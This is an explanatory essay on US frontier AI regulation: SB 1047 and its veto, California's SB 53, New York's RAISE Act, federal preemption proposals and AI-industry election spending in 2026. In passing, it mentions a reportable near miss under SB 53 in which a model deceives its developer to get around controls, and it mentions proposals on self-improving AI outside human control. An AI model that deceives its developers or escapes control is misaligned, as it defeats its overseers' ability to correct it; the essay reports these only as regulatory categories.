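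Y Combinator's founders claimed that companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Neither description matches the July text, which defined developers without mentioning location or business in California. a16z noticed the omission and argued that courts would presume the law stopped at the state border. Courts would have had to decide whether a company could avoid the bill by moving.

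### What did the August amendments change?

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a package of amendments on August 15. They were meant to appease critics including OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to the news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*. Most of the amendments match requests Anthropic made three weeks earlier. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

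| July 3 text | Final text | Who had asked or complained |
|---|---|---|
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement with no new criminal liability | Anthropic, a16z and Y Combinator's founders |
| New Frontier Model Division | No new division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks | Anthropic asked for this; a16z had criticised the division's discretion |
| Penalties for any violation | Penalties for developers' safety violations require harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
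| No minimum cost for fine-tuning | $10 million minimum, which no agency can change | Anthropic asked for at least $10 million; a16z had criticised the gap |
| "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law | a16z had called the old term vague; Anthropic wanted courts to weigh the quality of a company's protocol |
| Developers and cloud providers must publish uniform prices | Removed | Anthropic, other large companies and startups |
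| Specific tests set out before training | Tests recorded before release | Anthropic |

The final text also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests. Ramaswamy had warned that competitors could use such requests to obtain confidential information. The final text therefore resolved several of a16z's specific complaints, although the record doesn't show whether Wiener was responding to a16z, Anthropic or someone else.

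Wiener said the amendments met the industry's core concerns but not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred. One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of independent audits from 2028 to 2026.

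On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. It described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. Anthropic did not formally endorse the bill, but it would have had to comply with it and thought the burden was probably manageable. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

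OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress sent letters opposing the bill. The Democrats' opposition was awkward because the bill depended on a Democratic governor. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 and said she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. She and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom on August 15. On August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained with the bill's basic design. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represents San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

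In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign, Lovely argues that false claims spread from one opponent to the next. Lovely accuses Li and the members of Congress of misdescribing the bill. Pelosi cited them approvingly, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. If Lovely is right, a list of prominent opponents overstates how many reached their view independently. But members of Congress have staff who can read a bill, and some of their objections still applied after the bill was amended.

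The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 9, as the office reported in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill received.

### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected mainly that it regulated models according to their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He argued that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and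 their capabilities were developing, and should be able to keep pace with them.

a16z had made some of the same arguments. It too called the thresholds arbitrary, warned about innovation and wanted regulators to concentrate on how people use AI. Its partner Martin Casado set out the firm's view of evidence a few months later. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, argued that legislators should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. SB 1047 did contain a limited test of this kind, since it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

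But Newsom rejected much of a16z's case. The firm had told Wiener that existing criminal law covered the most serious harms and that the bill would bring California almost no benefit. Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also worried that the bill's thresholds would miss dangerous models, whereas a16z had complained that they would catch too many companies. He didn't mention jail, startups, open models or shutdown switches.

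Newsom's reasoning has gaps. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, but a shop that used a frontier model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under SB 1047. The model's developer would have had duties because the same model could also have helped someone attack a power grid, and the shop's harmless use didn't reduce that danger. His point about small models was sound, but it was a reason to extend the bill or pass another one alongside it. Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

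The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help the state, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. He could therefore reject this bill without appearing to oppose all AI regulation.

### How far does lobbying explain the veto?

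Casado told an audience in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he was biased and should have been one voice among many in the debate, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Fortune, which reported the remark, called the campaign a "winning crusade". The remark is good evidence that a16z helped set the terms of the public argument, but weaker evidence about Newsom's decision, because Casado had no obvious way of observing it.

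Newsom was under pressure from many others too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged him to veto the bill, and CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him afterwards. Large AI developers and senior members of his party opposed the bill. He also had economic reasons for caution. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Any governor would have worried about losing them, even without a campaign by venture capitalists.

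The bill's supporters also made mistakes that helped its opponents. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. Until August, the bill required AI companies to publish uniform prices, which had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes. By the time Wiener removed that provision and the perjury clause, critics had been attacking the bill for two months, and some had publicly committed to opposing it.

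Newsom repeated none of the campaign's false claims, but that doesn't show that those claims had no influence on him, because a governor's staff would avoid statements that the bill's sponsor could easily disprove. Lobbying filings show whom a16z paid but not what anyone told Newsom in private, and nobody can know what he would have done if the venture firms had not campaigned against the bill.

Newsom gave SB 1047's focus on large models as a main reason for his veto, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also singles out the largest companies. The biggest change was that SB 53 imposed weaker duties, without requiring reasonable care or banning the release of dangerous models. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds in the meantime, but the comparison suggests that he objected more to what SB 1047 required of developers than to how it selected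 them. Those requirements were also what a16z had most wanted to stop.

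## What happened to the bills in California, New York and Congress after 2024?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of outside experts for advice on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, co-led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill, but recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims.

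### How SB 53 became law

Wiener already had a modest bill before the legislature, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers at AI companies. In July 2025 he added transparency requirements close to what the experts had recommended. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the new emphasis on transparency, in California and elsewhere, partly to the fight over SB 1047. It noted that the new bills dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers. Carnegie's president had helped lead the expert group, so it was not a neutral observer, but the bill texts support its description.

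SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047, partly because its duties were lighter and most large developers already had the safety frameworks it required. Newsom could also present it as the product of advice he had requested, and one of the advisers was a well-known critic of SB 1047. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

Some of the industry still objected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, joined a coalition letter against the bill, complaining that California and New York were focusing on large developers and ignoring the risks of models from smaller ones. a16z had spent the previous year making nearly the opposite complaint, that frontier bills would crush small companies, so a legislator could hardly have satisfied both groups.

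a16z's objection was to the kind of law, and narrowing the bill didn't remove it. On September 2, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, named proposals in California and New York among those that risked exceeding a state's constitutional powers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, a year to the day after his veto. The firm had therefore seen off the standard of care and the ban on releasing dangerous models, but California now had a development rule, which a16z thinks no state should have. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law immediately became a top target in Washington.

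### The campaign for a veto in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with support from both parties. a16z and Y Combinator then backed what Bloomberg Law called a "lobbying blitz" to persuade Governor Hochul to veto it, and CCIA also asked her for a veto. A veto seemed possible because she had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI and had not said what she would do with this bill.

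New York governors, unlike California's, can bargain over a bill's text after it has passed by signing it on the understanding that the legislature will amend it early the next year. Hochul did this when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

The replacement dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, cut the fines, and changed which companies the heavier duties fell on. The June version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, while the final version uses the same revenue test as SB 53.

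Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. The June version defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version lowered the casualty threshold to California's figure of more than 50 people and created the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

a16z and Y Combinator asked for a veto and didn't get one. What they got was the removal of the ban, probably the part of the bill that threatened investors in frontier developers most. Their lobbying may have helped, but Hochul had another good reason to make the change. By December California had a law in force within weeks, and copying it let her answer the complaint that every state was inventing its own rules.

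The coordination continued in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The Illinois law adds a yearly cycle of obligations similar to those in the other two states. It also requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices, which neither of the other states does.

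### The ten-year moratorium

a16z had meanwhile been trying to move the whole question to Washington. In February 2025, Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, proposed a division of labour. Congress would make any law about the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. States would enforce their existing law on consumer protection, crime, civil rights and antitrust, and could run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products for a limited time under relaxed rules. He also discussed an idea from a bipartisan House task force, a temporary moratorium on state regulation while researchers gathered evidence about what AI and its regulation cost.

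House Republicans put a moratorium into that year's large tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to deploy. This went well beyond the line a16z draws between development and use, because it would also have blocked state laws on how employers use automated hiring software. The moratorium included no federal safety duties to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

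Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because once the compromise had failed, even supporters such as Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it.

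a16z supported the moratorium, though in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded discussion, Perault said he could see why state legislators felt it undermined the job voters had elected them to do. The firm's position in February had been that Congress should write the rules for model development, and in the summer it backed a bill under which nobody would. One can reconcile the two by treating the moratorium as the learning period Perault had described. But ten years is a long time to learn. Ten years before the Senate's vote, OpenAI did not exist.

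### The second attempt and the president's order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but couldn't gather enough support, and the final bill did not include it.

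On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

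An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, though it can make the law expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost grants. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after this order, and SB 53 took effect on January 1 as planned. The order was a partial success for a16z because it committed the administration to preemption but didn't overturn the state laws.

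The legislative framework that the White House published in 2026 came much closer to what a16z wanted. Perault and Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, discussed it with evident approval in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. The administration had organised its proposals around children, communities, copyright and censorship. The proposals on communities covered the cost of electricity for data centres, which most of the largest operators had promised to pay themselves. Perault welcomed the attention to AI-assisted fraud, which he saw as an example of regulating how AI is used, and said that few of the proposals concerned its development.

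McCune said a framework from the president was worth having, even though only Congress can pass a law, because members of Congress don't want to spend months on a bill that gets vetoed. He added that a president's party follows his lead on a subject this important. He was right about how bills advance, but Congress did not enact the framework, and the bills that members of both parties began to write in the summer of 2026 contained many rules on AI development.

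### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, days after Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of new models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use and deployment. This is close to the division a16z had asked Congress to make.

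In exchange, the draft would have put much of the state frontier laws into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They would also have had to hire a federally licensed outside auditor within a year, and again every six months, to check whether they were complying and whether their precautions were adequate. The auditors would have had access to unredacted documents. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

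FPF's comparison shows that the draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have imposed no frontier duties on a company with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas SB 53 requires even a small frontier developer to publish a report on each new model. Under the draft, an incident could be reportable even if no one was hurt. But the draft omitted the near miss that SB 53 covers, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

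FPF suggests that the draft's penalties may have been more lenient than those in the state laws, because the draft seemed to cap fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, whereas a state could perhaps penalise several violations on the same day. But the draft could have imposed a larger fine for a single long violation. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could have owed $30 million under the draft, but at most $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the failure as one violation.

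For a16z this was a mixed offer. It would have gained preemption of the laws it disliked and a clearer exemption for startups than California's, but it would have had to accept compulsory audits. Perault had dismissed such audits in the discussion of the White House framework as paperwork that burdens startups and brings little benefit. His objection about startups doesn't apply here, because the requirement would have covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

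The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The clause would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the clause a "generational mistake" that turned a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose preemption. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

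The sponsors revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists model reports, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the act would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research and development, which would spare startups. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive the incident reports.

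Capitol Releases reported that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now endorsed the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### The Senate's duty of care

Three senators were working on a stronger bill: Commerce Committee chair Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on their draft. The draft would have placed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block the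 release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws.

No state has gone that far. Newsom vetoed even SB 1047, which left the decision about release to the developer. Two years later, leading Republican senators were discussing a version that would let the federal government block releases, but they had published no text and hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that one option was to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

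The draft would have given a16z the preemption it wanted, but on terms it had shown no willingness to accept. McCune had already warned that if a regulator approved safety benchmarks written by the ten biggest laboratories, those laboratories could shape the rules so nobody else could compete. A power to block releases would raise the same concern more strongly.

The firm didn't have to fight the bill in committee, because the talks stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said in late September that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. The White House was another obstacle, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

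### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal, and proposals since then support that prediction. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two released on the same day in October: a House draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a framework on catastrophic risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

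The clearest break with preemption came on November 19, when Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could pass stricter laws. Maloy also wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, which shows that preemption divides Republicans too.

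In the Senate, AI became an issue in the contest for majority leader. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a regulatory plan from the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a select committee on AI, more outside evaluation of models, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

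| Federal proposal | Main duties on developers | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), from the June draft | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Preempts some, more narrowly than the draft | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; government could block a release | Overrides them | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
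| SAFE AI Act (November) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks; emergency power to stop a model | Leaves states free to go further | Outline only; sponsors still taking comments |
| Van Hollen's plan (November) | Independent evaluation; liability | Not settled | Proposal for the next Congress |

Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. According to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would still leave it short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill and the two-thirds majority in both chambers needed to override a veto. McCune's advice about needing the White House therefore applies to Democrats too, and that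 need gives a16z a reasonable chance of stopping a bill it dislikes. The preemption a16z has sought since 2025 now looks much harder to get.

### Would fifty sets of rules divide one market?

The practical case for preemption is that a company trains one model to offer everywhere and can't sensibly train another for each state. Perault asks readers to imagine a messaging company that must offer different products in Florida and California, and a traveller whose phone works differently in each state. He argues that large companies have the lawyers and engineers to cope with divergent rules, while a startup may not have a single full-time lawyer.

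The argument has support well beyond a16z. Trahan and two other Democrats backed the FRONTIER Act, and one of them, Scott Peters, praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Adam Thierer told Congress that California and New York should not dictate policy for the whole country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He counted almost 50 AI-related bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York.

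The number of bills is poor evidence for the claim about frontier models. a16z says states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills fail, and many of these covered subjects that a16z wants to leave to the states, such as AI in schools or hospitals. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who took part in the firm's discussion and broadly shares its view, estimated that the "vast majority" were narrow and addressed local concerns.

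The few frontier AI laws that states have enacted are much alike. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that those of California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and together form a coherent regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws still differ on reporting deadlines, audits and ownership filings. A company can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule on each point, which is more expensive than complying with one law but far less expensive than building a separate model for each of the three states.

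The resemblance weakens one of a16z's complaints but strengthens another, that a single large state could "set the rules for the nation". If every developer follows the strictest state, that is roughly what happens. Voters in Montana, for example, have no say in what the Illinois legislature requires of OpenAI. How much they would mind depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan imposes little on Montanans and may protect them.

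The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current law. The three states don't have to keep their laws similar, and Senator Gounardes's two bills would already move New York's away from California's. Someone who expects the laws to diverge has a good reason to want Congress to act before companies have built their compliance around each one.

### Does the Constitution stop the states?

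Perault and Ramaswamy also make a legal argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long held that this limits the states even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A court may also strike down a law that treats all businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

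The two a16z writers rely mainly on the second rule. They argue that state AI bills demand expensive administrative work, which imposes heavy costs far beyond the state's borders and yields little local benefit. They write that many such bills "risk crossing that line", which is more cautious than saying the Constitution bars states from regulating model development. Ramaswamy and Frazier add that under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, states obstructed each other's trade so badly that the union seemed in danger, and that the framers gave Congress the commerce power to prevent this.

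The argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork came from other states, and farmers there would have to change how they raised pigs. The justices rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because most of its practical effects fall outside the state. They disagreed about how courts should weigh burdens against benefits, so a challenge on that ground remains possible. A developer could point out that making separate models for different states is much harder than raising some pigs for California and others for Texas.

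Frazier compares state rules on AI development to letting California redesign the engine of every car. Both sides can use the example, because California's own emissions standards did shape car engines across the country for decades, but only under a special permission that Congress had written into federal law.

The constitutional argument was strongest against provisions that are now gone. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act could have stopped a company from releasing a model, which might have placed a large burden on the national market, but SB 1047 was vetoed and negotiation removed that provision from the RAISE Act. SB 53 requires documents and incident reports but lets developers decide how to build their models. It also doesn't favour Californian companies, since several of the biggest developers it regulates are based there.

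### Acting in place of Congress

State legislators often say that they act because Congress has not. Frazier regards this as close to admitting that they are exceeding their authority, because a legislator who claims to be protecting the whole country is claiming a power that states don't have. Perault and Ramaswamy likewise write that states don't gain the authority to fill the gap when Congress doesn't act.

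They are right that Congress's inaction creates no new authority, but the states already had authority. As Ramaswamy himself explained, states have a general power to legislate for their residents' welfare, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. New York needs no permission to protect its residents from a cyberattack on their power grid, and a sponsor's hope that the law would also protect Ohioans doesn't make it invalid. Congress's inaction gives states a political reason to use their power. Between the veto of SB 1047 and December 2026, the only U.S. laws enacted with duties written specifically for frontier developers were state laws.

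That record is also why critics distrust preemption that arrives before a federal standard. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. General laws on fraud or negligence might still have applied, as a16z says they should, but no law would have required a developer to say how it guards against a catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI criticised the June draft, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

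In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking for the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards and for states to remain free to add to them. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, objected in particular to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

A federal floor like the one Jacobs proposes would close the gap but leave the patchwork of state laws, since states could still pass different rules above it. Combining preemption with real duties, as the June draft does, gives developers one set of rules, but Congress might not update them as models change. The draft's three-year limit was a sensible answer to that risk, because states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing more. Whether three years is short enough depends on how fast the models improve. The state legislators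 who wrote to Congress in June evidently thought it wasn't, and warned that a freeze would prevent them from acting while AI was advancing quickly.

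## What did the investors' election spending achieve in 2026?

a16z's founders put far more money into the 2026 elections than the firm spends on lobbying. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Most of the candidates it supported in the 2026 primaries won, many of them incumbents whom nobody expected to lose. In November it lost the close races it had chosen. The network also meant to warn legislators against sponsoring bills like the RAISE Act, and election results are a poor guide to whether the warning worked.

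### The method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the AI network, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as raising an enormous fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry on regulation, and spending on allies or possible allies in both parties.

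A fund of that size can worry every member of Congress, although it can afford serious campaigns against only a few. Its first target therefore has to be conspicuous. In 2024 Fairshake campaigned against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. After he lost, the group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Other senators could see the risk to themselves even if Fairshake spent nothing against them.

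Helping candidates who will win anyway is much cheaper. A super PAC can buy advertisements for them, often for a few hundred thousand dollars, and a member of Congress who has had that help has some reason to take the industry's calls. Backing likely winners also improves the super PAC's record. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman claimed that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had supported the losing side.

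CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) credits Fairshake's 2024 campaign with a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. President Trump also wanted that law, so Fairshake's campaign wasn't solely responsible for it. The method also might not work as well for AI. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, and most had no strong feelings about its regulation. By contrast, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* pointed out that populist anger at the AI industry was growing faster than either party had expected.

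### Leading the Future and its rival

By early November 2026, Leading the Future had received $125 million from a16z and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). It had paid out roughly $52 million, most of it to two affiliated committees. Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans, received $20 million each.

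Having two arms lets the same donors support Democrats and Republicans with opposing messages. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. This is a reasonable way to win votes, but it gives the winning candidate no mandate on AI regulation.

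Voters also had trouble finding out who made the advertisements. Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission hid who finally received their money by routing more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence.

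The opposing network, Public First, formed in response to Leading the Future. Its founders are Brad Carson, who also runs the anti-preemption group ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders know less about its funding than about Leading the Future's. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to a Democratic arm called Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to a Republican one called Defending Our Values, and $1 million to a bipartisan super PAC, which passed nearly all the money it spent to the other two. Public First's advertisements also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience, and the ones Koltai describes didn't mention AI either.

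Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations. Anthropic (2026) states that both were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence an election. However, this money lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

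The two networks disagree less about policy than their rivalry suggests. Both told CNBC they wanted some federal rules, and both want to protect children online. Leading the Future wants a single national framework. Public First has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The network supported the amended RAISE Act that Hochul signed, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Punishing him for that makes sense if the aim was to deter other legislators from pushing for similar laws.

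By mid-February 2026, the network had spent $1.1 million on attacks on Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent just over $8 million. Public First's spending was estimated at about $12 million that week and about $15 million in later reports. According to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Bores's supporters, including other groups, spent $19 million in total, which was more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

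Bores had predicted that the attacks would avoid AI, because polls showed broad support for safety rules. The first attack was about the RAISE Act, but he was mostly right about the rest, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). On the other side, Public First presented the attacks as proof that Bores would crack down on corporate power. Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* reports that a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen ran advertisements for Bores that blamed AI for "giant data centers" and their water use. This was an odd argument to make for Bores, because his main opponent, Micah Lasher, wanted a moratorium on building data centres and Bores did not.

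Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second in a field of five. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested afterwards that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

It isn't clear that the $8 million caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks did make Bores famous and bring in donations. But little-known candidates often gain support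 during a campaign, and $19 million of friendly advertising would have helped anyone. Nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

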